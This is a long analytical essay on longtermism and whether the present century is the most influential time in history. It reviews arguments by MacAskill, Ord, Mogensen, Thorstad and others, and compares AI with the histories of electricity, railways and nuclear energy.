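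Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more precise argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research from consumer goods into safety. In his model,

risk = constant × (consumption)^ε ÷ (safety output)^β

where ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both are 1, a society that doubles its consumption and triples its safety output cuts the risk by a third. Aschenbrenner shows that under a range of conditions the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero, although it may rise for centuries first.

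Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main objections. The first is that the risks that worry pessimists most come from technology rather than consumption, and technology can also make safety work dangerous. For example, he notes that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The second is that the model describes what societies ought to do, which they may not do in practice. Every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it pays for one, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

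Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote because the subject is too large for his paper. This is a substantial gap, since most people who make the turning-point argument expect AI to decide how the time of perils ends. One reason AI could lower the risk is that AI more capable than people can be developed for the first time only once. If that goes well, that particular danger may not return. On Ord's figures, removing AI from the total would lower the risk from 1 in 6 to roughly 1 in 15. Even if that happened after a single century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only 0.25v, compared with 0.1v if the risk never fell.

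So AI would also have to protect people against engineered diseases, war and the dangers of future inventions. Bostrom has suggested that it might do this by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage all such risks. MacAskill's AGI-enforced treaties could do something similar without a world government, if each side could inspect the other's machines. Either way, the AI would need lasting power over what anyone may build to keep the risk near zero for millions of years. This power would be much like that of an AI-enforced constitution, which could make a tyranny permanent. Ord's hope for safety followed by a long period of reflection therefore depends on whether people could make a few prohibitions permanent, such as a ban on engineered plagues, and leave later generations free to change everything else.

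## How likely it is that we live at the most influential time

Even if how a transition goes shapes the world for millions of years, people alive now might have no more influence over it than people who live later. MacAskill has made the most detailed case that they have no more influence, which would make step 5 false. His critics have found real faults in that case, and by 2025 he had partly changed his mind.

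### Spending now or investing

MacAskill's measure, influentialness, counts only direct spending, because a longtermist with money can always invest it and spend it later. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter, one dollar growing by 5 percent a year becomes about 17,000 dollars in 200 years. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries gives up very little of the future.

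The real advantage of waiting is smaller, because the world economy grows too. If investments return one percentage point more than the economy grows, a fund's share of the economy rises only about sevenfold in 200 years (1.01^200 ≈ 7.3). If a donor's influence depends on that share, spending now is better only if a given share does more than seven times as much good today as it would in 200 years. Civilisation may also not survive long enough to spend the money. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe applied to each of the two centuries, the chance of surviving both would be about 69 percent, which lowers the threshold to about five. Either way, investing could still be better than spending in the most influential century in history if that century led by only a narrow margin.

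Later people may also make better decisions. In one of MacAskill's examples, a donor has a 60 percent chance of making the right decision, and a future person would have an 80 percent chance. If the right decision produces 1 unit of good, passing the money on gains an expected 0.2 units even if it earns no interest.

MacAskill tests the claim that people alive now are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. This is bolder than Parfit's claim about the next few centuries. MacAskill chose it because a donor who expects the decisive century to come 500 years from now should save money for that century.

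### The base-rate argument

MacAskill starts from a principle that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Before looking at evidence about your own position, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from everyone who ever lives. There are 5.4 million people in Scotland, so a Scot should begin with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is

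1 million ÷ 100 trillion = 1 in 100 million

He considers 100 trillion a low figure. A billion people per century for a billion years would total 10,000 trillion. If humanity settled a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, the total could reach a trillion trillion, and the chance would then be 1 in a million trillion.

Good evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Statisticians measure its strength by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A factor of 100 counts as decisive, and a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of significance has a factor of about 3. The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in are informal and mostly about future events. MacAskill can't see how they could be three million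 times as strong as the evidence from such a trial.

Counting a million people as "the very most influential" makes a large difference to the probability, though he says that little depends on the exact number. About 7.7 billion people were alive when he first made the argument, and the chance that a random person is among the 7.7 billion most influential out of 100 trillion is about 1 in 13,000. The rest of the improbability comes from asking which living people are in the top million, and an educated person with money to give away already has some reason to think they are unusually influential.

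### Suspicious as well as improbable

Unlikely things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe what we see when someone deals the cards face up. But if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. A shuffled pack is as likely to be in perfect order as in any other, but the perfect order is suspicious because another plausible explanation would make it likely.

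MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in the same way, because people who reason badly could easily conclude that they live at the most important time. Current events are vivid, future technologies are unknown, and past ones are easy to take for granted. He adds that people like himself and Parfit want the world to take extinction more seriously, which may bias them towards arguments that the danger is high.

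He put numbers on this in an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which asks about centuries instead of people. Suppose that one ordinary century in a hundred looks decisive to those who live in it. The fact that ours looks decisive is then at most 100 times likelier if it really is. That would raise a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. Taking everything together, he put the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1 and 1 percent, but called the range made-up and very unstable. He gave no such estimate in the later chapter, which Ben Snodin regrets in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*

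The limit of 100 applies to a vague sense that we live at an unusually important time. More specific evidence could be much stronger if people in ordinary centuries would hardly ever have had anything like it. The argument from suspicion is therefore a good reason to distrust that feeling, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from measurements of AI progress could be.

The 2019 post also considers the possibility that later people will run many simulations of history's most decisive period, in which case anyone who seems to live in that period may be in a simulation. MacAskill prefers the explanation that some of the arguments for the hinge claim are weak.

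A donor could also avoid the very low starting probability by claiming only that the present is the most influential time their money could reach, perhaps within the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts that this restricted claim is much more plausible but still thinks it unlikely. If this century and the nine after it were equally likely to be the most influential, this one would start with a 1 in 10 chance, so the answer would depend more on what is known about the coming centuries. MacAskill adds that people who hold Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of AI can't limit themselves to the restricted claim, because on that view the arrival of superintelligent AI decides everything that follows.

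### Mogensen on the starting probability

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at the Global Priorities Institute, says he thinks the base-rate argument is aimed at the wrong claim. He points out that MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live. Anyone who learned that this assumption was true could stop worrying about extinction this century, whereas Parfit used "the hinge of history" to mean the period when preventing extinction is most urgent. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk that there will be none.

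This change greatly affects the arithmetic. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to work out 1/N for each possible future and average the results. This gives a very different number from averaging N first and then dividing 1 by that average.

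Mogensen considers a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, in which case N is 7,700. To complete the example, suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people follow, so N is 10^18.

- Averaging N first: 1 ÷ (0.1 × 7,700 + 0.9 × 10^18) ≈ 1 in 10^18
- Averaging 1/N, as the self-sampling assumption requires: 0.1 ÷ 7,700 + 0.9 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 1 in 77,000

The correct starting probability is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Because there is a 10 percent chance that no generation follows the present one, it can't fall below 1 in 77,000, however many people live in the other 90 percent of cases. Raising it from there to 10 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is far more than the 100 that counts as decisive but less than a thousandth of what MacAskill demanded. If the question is instead whether the present generation as a whole is the most influential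 of those remaining, the starting probability is at least 10 percent because of that same 10 percent chance.

MacAskill had partly anticipated this in a correction he added to the 2019 post in March 2020. He wrote that the claim worth discussing is that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future also lies ahead. Nearly all of Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which nobody follows us, and those futures don't support the combined claim. Mogensen's reply therefore works well for someone who thinks only that the present is dangerous and that a lot depends on it. It works much less well for someone who also expects humanity to survive and fill the galaxy, and who believes that people now alive will have been among the most influential of the trillions who ever live.

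MacAskill's version of the argument also fails if it counts only people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so a random person has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential so far. But Mogensen notes that nobody can send money to the past, and MacAskill himself believes that people today are more influential than everyone before them.

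### Ord's alternative

In a comment on the 2019 post, Toby Ord argues that earlier times should start with a higher probability of being the most influential than later ones, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or locks in its values in one century, it can't do so in the next. He therefore rejects treating our time as a random pick from all of history.

Suppose the chance of such an event is the same every century, but we don't know what it is. If we start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n centuries without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. If our species is 2,000 centuries old, that gives 1 in 2,002. A variant that Ord prefers gives 1/(2n + 2), or 1 in 4,002.

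He then measures history in lives instead of years. By his figure, about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. That raises the starting probability to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with the variant, and fairly modest evidence could push it above 10 percent.

MacAskill replied that Ord's rule gives strange answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have had to think it 50 percent likely that nobody stronger would ever be born, even if she knew that billions would follow. Nor do the probabilities add up. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives

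1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. A lock-in this century would not make people now alive influential if no one could affect it.

Ord answered that he would use the rule only where nobody knows how many people will live, or where an early event rules out later ones, and not for questions like who is strongest. He also objected that MacAskill's method implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, even after we look at the evidence. This objection is strong because nobody would be surprised if humanity's last century were also among its most influential, so a method that makes it nearly impossible for the next century to be that influential also makes it nearly impossible for it to be the last.

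Ord admits that his rule has its own problem, since it implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event. MacAskill suggested that such a long period without it should persuade us that the chance per century is very low. In his later chapter, he called Ord's proposal a red herring, because any reasons to think that early people are more influential should be treated as evidence, not built into the starting probability.

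Neither of them has shown that the other's starting point is unreasonable, and giving even a little weight to Ord's would change the result. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that Ord's 5 percent is right starts at about 0.5 percent and needs a Bayes factor of only about 22 to reach 10 percent. Ord accepts that this effect would shrink or vanish if the weights were chosen before accounting for the 2,000 quiet centuries.

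### Early extinction or small influence

If it is surprising to be among the most important people in a very long history, it would be less surprising in a short one. Mogensen explored this in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019). Suppose 10 billion people live through the time of perils and are more important than anyone else. If humanity dies out soon, 100 billion people will have lived and these 10 billion will be 10 percent of them. If it survives, 100 trillion will live and they will be 0.01 percent. Someone who starts out only 5 percent confident of early extinction, and then takes account of being one of the important 10 billion, would reason as follows:

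1. Early extinction: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
2. Long survival: 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095
3. Probability of early extinction: 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.000095) ≈ 98 percent

The argument descends from Brandon Carter and John Leslie's Doomsday Argument, which uses birth order instead of importance. Few people accept the older version. One common reply is that you are more likely to exist if the total population is larger, so your existence is evidence for a long future, and this exactly cancels the effect of your birth order. Mogensen thinks this evidence can cancel only one such effect. In his view, it has already cancelled the effect of finding yourself at a particular place and time. After that, you learn nothing new from your birth order, but you do from your importance.

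That step is open to doubt. On his own assumptions, the same 10 billion people are important whether the future is short or long. Someone who has already taken into account which of those people they are may learn nothing more from being among them.

Mogensen also describes a way to avoid the gloomy conclusion. People are important in his sense only if they can change the probability of extinction. Perhaps they can't, because their efforts lose all effect in passing through large institutions. He leans towards this answer, though he says he doesn't know. Supposing that the danger never passes would not avoid the gloomy conclusion, because humanity would then probably die out fairly soon anyway.

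If Mogensen is right, the turning-point argument combines two beliefs that are hard to hold together: that people now have great power over the future, and that the future will be long. Weakening either belief makes work on the transition less valuable to a longtermist. But Mogensen leaves open whether preventing extinction would still be among the best things to do, because a very small influence over a very large number of lives can have a high expected value.

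### Knowledge has kept rising

MacAskill's other main argument doesn't depend on any starting probability. He thinks that people's influentialness has grown over time, mainly because they know more, and that it will probably keep growing. For example, most of us would prefer that a well-educated European in 1600 had left his money to us instead of using it himself. He believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed by themselves in piles of straw, and he thought slavery was natural and torture was just. He had never heard of the danger from asteroids and could have done nothing about it.

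The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, but MacAskill thinks we can still spend money better than people could then. Scientists only worked out the idea of a nuclear winter in the 1980s. Philosophers had hardly studied the ethics of creating people before Parfit's 1984 book, and without that work a donor would have had less reason to prioritise preventing extinction. Our knowledge still has large gaps. For example, nobody has a good theory of how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value, or knows how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. People who fill these gaps should be able to spend money better than we can. MacAskill doesn't conclude that altruists should wait for ever, because learning will slow down and each generation that waits has less future left to affect.

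A commenter on the 2019 post objected that opportunities to do good get worse as more people take them. Eradicating smallpox did far more good for the money than most health programmes can today, and founding a new field of research does more per person than making an established field 1 percent bigger. Another dollar may therefore do little in a future society full of wise and well-funded altruists. The commenter also argued that earlier altruists could have known about today's risks, since Alan Turing and other computing pioneers discussed the dangers of AI, and people feared engineered plagues in the early twentieth century.

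The extrapolation also assumes that humanity will survive and that nobody will lock in the important choices before later, more knowledgeable people can make them. In his later work on lock-in, MacAskill himself argues that a long history of change is poor evidence that change will continue, and the same reasoning weakens the extrapolation.

### What counts as investing?

Mogensen thinks a deeper problem with the argument from rising knowledge is that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes spending from investing. MacAskill counts both financial investment and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investing. Yet he suggests that people in 1600 might have been influential by shaping lasting values through religious institutions, and he treats that as direct spending. It is hard to see why persuading people to become altruists should count as investing if persuading them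 to give up torture does not. It is also unclear how to classify spending money on recruiting altruists or giving existing ones more power.

Longtermists do everything for the sake of distant benefits. If investing meant using resources for the sake of a distant benefit, all their spending would count as investment, and they couldn't choose between investing and spending in other ways.

Mogensen argues that, even with a clear line, a donor needs to know whether spending beats investing now, not whether the value of spending has risen. Suppose a unit of resources could do 1 unit of good in 1600 whether someone spent or invested it, and today it can do 10 units either way. Influentialness has risen tenfold, but the donor has no more reason to wait than before. MacAskill compares what past people could have achieved by spending and says little about what they could have achieved by investing.

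Mogensen also asks whose beliefs should count when we say that people in 1600 could do little good. MacAskill says that the probabilities in his definition are ours, but judged by our knowledge, some of the options those people had might have been excellent. Moral error also shouldn't reduce how much good someone *can* do, only how much they are likely to do. Mogensen suggests imagining that the person had tried to do the most good, letting them choose by their own beliefs, and then judging their choice by ours. This seems to fit what MacAskill meant, but it doesn't help with the line between spending and investing, which Mogensen considers the more serious problem.

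### One planet and fast growth

One of the two arguments for the hinge claim that MacAskill takes seriously is that everyone still lives on a single planet. A single disaster could therefore affect everyone, any given sum of money is a larger share of the total than it would be in a civilisation spread across the stars, and almost anyone can communicate with anyone else at once. He thinks this should greatly raise the probability that we live at the most influential time. But like Thorstad, he doubts that settling a second planet would make people much safer. People may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even if they spread through the solar system, messages would take only hours. The argument therefore gives no reason to think the present century is more influential than others in that period.

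He finds the argument from fast growth stronger. Growth at anything like the present rate must end within about 10,000 years, and while it lasts people move quickly through the possible inventions, which makes them more likely to reach one that decides the future. Even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth implies at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. Spreading that 10 percent evenly over the hundred centuries gives this century a 0.1 percent chance, the lower end of his 2019 estimate. Fast change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces an advantage that patient altruists would otherwise have.

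In a 2021 post on who bears the burden of proof, Karnofsky accepts that a century picked at random from billions of years would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important, and says this was close to his biggest reason for hesitating in the past. But he thinks we already know this isn't a random century, even before looking at AI, partly because growth can continue at its present rate for only another 80 centuries or so. He therefore rejects the common reaction that any forecast of transformative AI this century needs exceptionally good arguments.

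He is right that we can't treat the century as a random draw once we know how unusual it is. Someone who was sure that the most important century would come during the period of fast growth, but had no idea which of the next 80 it would be, would start with a probability of 1 in 80 for each. But they would need a separate argument for being sure, because an unusual century needn't be an influential one. It also takes a much stronger argument to show that people alive when a technology arrives will have more influence than anyone after them than to forecast that companies will build it by 2100. The forecast is an ordinary prediction, and nobody has to show that this is the most important century to make it.

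### How MacAskill's view changed

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, MacAskill said he had changed his view on when advanced AI might arrive. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion, and had redirected his research to prepare for it.

Asked about his earlier scepticism, MacAskill contrasted two ways of forecasting. His old argument took the outside view, in which forecasters assume that broad trends will continue and so consider it very unlikely that we live at a crucial moment. Forecasters who take the inside view study how a particular process works. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. MacAskill said he had been comparing the two approaches informally since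 2017, and that people in his circle who took the inside view had done better on the pandemic, solar power and AI. He wished he had made the comparison more formal. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, tend not to share his present views.

His other reason was better evidence about AI, including rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and models that do fairly well on tests of AI research. He also argued that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time", because AI will go from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

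This last point answers one of his own objections in the chapter, that fast growth couldn't distinguish the present from other centuries in the next few thousand years. A rise in investment that can't be repeated does distinguish this decade, if it leads to AI that can do most research. The forecasting record is only partly relevant to his worry that people reason badly about their own importance, because predicting the price of solar panels a few years ahead is much easier than judging what will matter in a million years, and forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

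He did not explain in that answer what was wrong with the base-rate argument or what starting probability he would now use, and he did not return to the argument that later people will know more. He seems to find the evidence more impressive than he did before, without having retracted his account of how much evidence the claim needs. His Forethought estimate from the same year, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, implies that he considers the century extremely important. But it leaves about two thirds of the variance for later, which is far from the view that everything is decided now. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he discussed how far AI systems should do what their users want and how far they should have values of their own.

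A donor who expects AI to settle some important questions within ten years doesn't need to rank this century against all others. Money that arrives in 200 years would be too late to affect those questions, however much it had grown. The donor then has to judge how much will be left to decide afterwards, and whether anything they can pay for now would change the outcome.

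## Earlier technologies and the use of AI so far as tests of the claim

Anyone who claims to live at a turning point is predicting how later generations will see the present. People have often made such predictions, and they made promises about several earlier technologies much like those now made about AI, so past claims can be compared with what happened.

### Do people recognise turning points as they happen?

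In the third century BCE, the adviser Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill gives this as an example of how present events seem more important than they are. But Li Si was partly right. The king conquered the other states and became the First Emperor, and although his dynasty soon fell, later rulers kept returning to the idea of a single empire. The case is weak evidence either way, because Li Si's words are known only because the conquest succeeded, and advisers who said the same to kings who lost have mostly left no record.

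Other people missed large changes that had already begun. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines went into operation. Smith mentioned steam engines only in passing, and thought a country would stop growing once it had as much wealth as its soil, climate and position allowed.

Anyone can collect such examples for either side. Risi, Sharma and three colleagues ran a more systematic test in *Predicting history* (2019), using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, State Department historians chose 1,723 of them, about one in 1,100, for the official record of US foreign policy. The diplomats had not rated the cables' importance, so the researchers inferred their views from 22 labels, such as the secrecy level or a marker for the personal attention of the president or secretary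 of state. They gave each label a weight and added up the weights to score each cable.

Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables dealt with major events such as the Iranian Revolution. When the researchers mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the scores separated the two groups well. They did much worse on the full set of cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen only 168. A machine-learning model trained on the texts and labels of the earlier cables did better, but still missed most of the important ones.

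| Method | Cables flagged as historic | Flagged and later chosen | Chosen but missed | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 151 | 2.2% |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 | 13.5% |

The model's record is somewhat better than it looks, because 83 of its 173 wrong choices were about the same subjects as its right ones.

These figures also illustrate MacAskill's base-rate argument. The diplomats' labels were about 43 times as likely to flag a cable that historians later chose as one they passed over. For the model, the ratio was about 300, well above the 100 that counts as decisive. Yet most flagged cables were not chosen, because historians chose only about one in 1,900 of all cables. So a contemporary's sense that something is historic deserves some weight, but it can't by itself overcome very low starting odds.

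The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even someone who knew everything about the present couldn't tell which events were historic, because that depends on what happens next. One cable that the model ranked near the bottom was part of a review of the State Department's refusal to hire gay people. It looked like routine administration at the time, but scholars now see it as a moment in the history of gay rights.

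But a cable reports a single event, whereas the case for AI rests partly on trends that people can measure for years. Technologies whose importance people tried to judge early are a better comparison.

### Electricity in factories

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that took a long time to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to David (1990), only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories around that time (the newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats the second figure). David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting the economist Robert Solow's joke about computers.

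The gains came much later, and quickly. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of industry, so a few lucky inventions can't have been the cause.

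The delay had a lot to do with the design of existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first electric motors mostly went into these factories, where each motor turned a shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but left everything else as it was, and owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still worked.

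During and after the First World War, electricity from large power stations became cheaper, and firms invested heavily in new plants. They could now give each machine its own motor, which removed the need for shafts and for walls strong enough to hold them. Factories could spread out on one floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and repairs in one department no longer stopped the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

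David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The First World War and then new immigration laws ended this, and by the early 1920s the hourly pay of industrial workers, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often, which suited electrified factories because a careless worker could disrupt the whole flow of production.

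The history of electricity, like that of early industrialisation, shows that weak productivity figures don't rule out a large effect later, but it is poor evidence that one will follow. Economists study electricity because it succeeded, and a technology that never raises productivity much can have the same disappointing early record. David and Wright also worry that economists now list so many general-purpose technologies, including lasers and flexible manufacturing, that they may not all have been revolutionary.

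Even in its best decade, electricity was associated with growth far below the 30 percent a year that Davidson calls explosive. Total factor productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing during the 1920s, but by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole.

Electric motors mainly replaced another source of power, and people still had to work out how to rearrange factories. A machine that could replace office workers and engineers might help with that work, so the delay could be shorter. Software also spreads without new buildings. But firms' contracts, procedures and legal duties assume human staff, and a hospital can't change those as quickly as it can install a program.

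### Railways and the cost of doing without them

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if it had never had railways. Most people assumed that railways had been indispensable. Fogel compared them with the next best option, which was to send goods by water and wagon. He measured their value by their social saving, which Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines as the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it did after an innovation without it:

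social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought at the new price

If a million people buy something for 8 dollars that used to cost 10, the social saving is 2 million dollars.

Fogel's estimate of the saving from railways was surprisingly small. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) gives it as 2.7 percent of the economy, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* gives it as 5 percent at most. The two figures probably cover different freight, since Fogel worked out the saving on farm goods in detail and then set an upper limit for all freight. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* recommends Fogel's work to business students as a warning against overstating the benefits of new things.

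Critics think Robert Fogel understated the economic benefits of railways. Thomas Holmes questioned the assumption that boat operators would have kept prices as low without competition from railways. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent. More canals would have prevented only 13 percent of that loss, and better country roads 20 percent. Yet the total loss would still have been only 3.2 percent of national output, because land was a small part of the economy.

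The largest correction comes from manufacturing. On average, manufacturers in a county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. This suggests they were producing less than was worthwhile, perhaps because they couldn't borrow or because they kept prices high. If a railway helped such a county sell another $1 million of goods, the extra inputs cost about $800,000 and the economy gained the other $200,000. Fogel's method leaves out this gain because it assumes extra output is worth only what it costs to make. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the missing gain at 5.5 percent, which roughly triples his estimate.

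They also estimated that the loss would have been 27 percent if fewer immigrants had come to an America without railways. But much of that loss comes from the smaller population, and the missing immigrants would have lived and worked somewhere else, so it is not a good measure of how much poorer the average person would have been.

It helps to compare these losses with ordinary growth. The American economy was growing by about 4 percent a year at the time. If they are all treated as losses of output, the country would have reached its 1890 level this much later without railways:

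| Estimate | Loss | Delay at 4 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | 2.7% | About 8 months |
| Fogel plus the missing gain in manufacturing | 8.2% | About 2 years |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, with a smaller population | 27% | About 8 years |

Railways were among the most celebrated inventions of the nineteenth century, but none of these estimates suggests that growth depended on them. Industrialisation involved a cluster of inventions, many of which could partly replace one another.

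The railway case also bears on estimates for AI. Acemoglu's forecast adds up savings on existing tasks, much as Fogel's method does. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that the gap between American manufacturers' costs and sales was similar in the nineteenth century to what it is now. If AI brought as much extra gain as railways did, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent over ten years would rise to about 2 percent. However, railways brought this extra gain by drawing more workers and materials into production. A technology that replaces workers could do the opposite, which would remove part of the gain.

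Social savings can also overstate a technology's benefit. According to Leunig, when the price of something falls tenfold and people buy ten times as much, the benefit is only 26 percent of the social saving, because people would not have bought most of that quantity at the old price. For example, someone who asks a chatbot a hundred legal questions a month has not saved a hundred lawyers' fees. The error could be very large for a cheap machine that can do nearly any job.

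Fogel's question also doesn't fit general labour replacement very well. He could estimate what the alternative to railways would have cost because boats and wagons existed and would have carried much the same goods. If machines did the research as well as the work, much of what they produced would be new and have no earlier price to compare.

### Nuclear energy

Experts both underestimated and overestimated nuclear energy. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and in 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

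Expectations for peaceful uses of nuclear energy then became far too high. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Nuclear plants supplied roughly 17 percent of the world's electricity at their peak in the 1990s and now supply about 9 percent. The fuel was cheap, but the plants were expensive to build, and in many countries their costs rose as safety rules tightened and projects ran late. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made voters more hostile to nuclear power. A prediction that nuclear power would surge after a slow start, as electricity had, would have been wrong.

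Nuclear weapons mattered more than nuclear power. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and is now around 12,000. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that few people consider either the weapons or nuclear power a general-purpose technology. So a poor economic record doesn't show that a technology is unimportant, and its main effect may come from a use that its promoters prefer not to publicize.

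Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, counts nuclear weapons among seven upheavals, from writing to the internet, that societies eventually absorbed into new institutions, in this case deterrence and treaties. He offers little evidence beyond the list, which is biased because an upheaval that ended civilisation would have left nobody to record it. He also notes that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs rare materials and a large industry, while anyone can copy a model once its files are public.

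Nuclear energy is a poor guide to the economics of replacing labour, since even free electricity would have needed people to use it. It is more informative about control. A few governments limited who had nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This suggests that people can have some influence over a dangerous technology after it appears.

### How common are sudden jumps?

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for technologies that had suddenly jumped ahead of their earlier trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the record for the longest bridge had been growing by 10 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 1,000 metres, the jump would be worth about 100 years.

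In 38 trends, the researchers found ten events that were clearly worth more than 100 years of progress each, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten included an Egyptian pyramid, an enormous steamship, the George Washington Bridge, a material that superconducts at unusually warm temperatures, and two telegraph cables across the Atlantic. The first nuclear weapons made the largest jump, worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy that a given weight of explosive releases, though it was unclear whether they made explosions cheaper.

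The researchers looked mainly at trends where they already suspected a jump, so we can't use their count to estimate how often an ordinary technology makes one. The count does show that sudden jumps happen, which counters the claim that technology always advances gradually.

The list is less helpful to someone who expects a jump in AI to transform the world. Most of the ten events hardly changed how people lived. The main exceptions are the bomb and the telegraph cables, which DeLong credits with helping to bring about the turning point of 1870. A bridge may be far longer than any before it because somebody decided to pay for it, while steam power and electric motors, which changed a great deal, improved over decades. None of the ten trends measured anything as broad as the ability to do people's jobs, and broad measures tend to change more smoothly because they average many separate advances.

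### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on Paul David's history of electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI could matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they call it "normal" because they think its large effects will take decades and that people can stay in control of it.

They distinguish several stages that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build applications on it, such as a program that drafts doctors' notes. People and organisations then adopt the applications and change how they work to get the benefit. Progress at the first stage can be very fast, while budgets, training, laws and habits limit the pace of the later ones.

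Medicine is one of their examples. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it in 2021, it missed about two thirds of cases. Organisations have good reasons to move slowly where errors can kill, and regulators often require them to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that counting users exaggerates how much people use a technology. An August 2024 survey found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Because most of them used it rarely, their use amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

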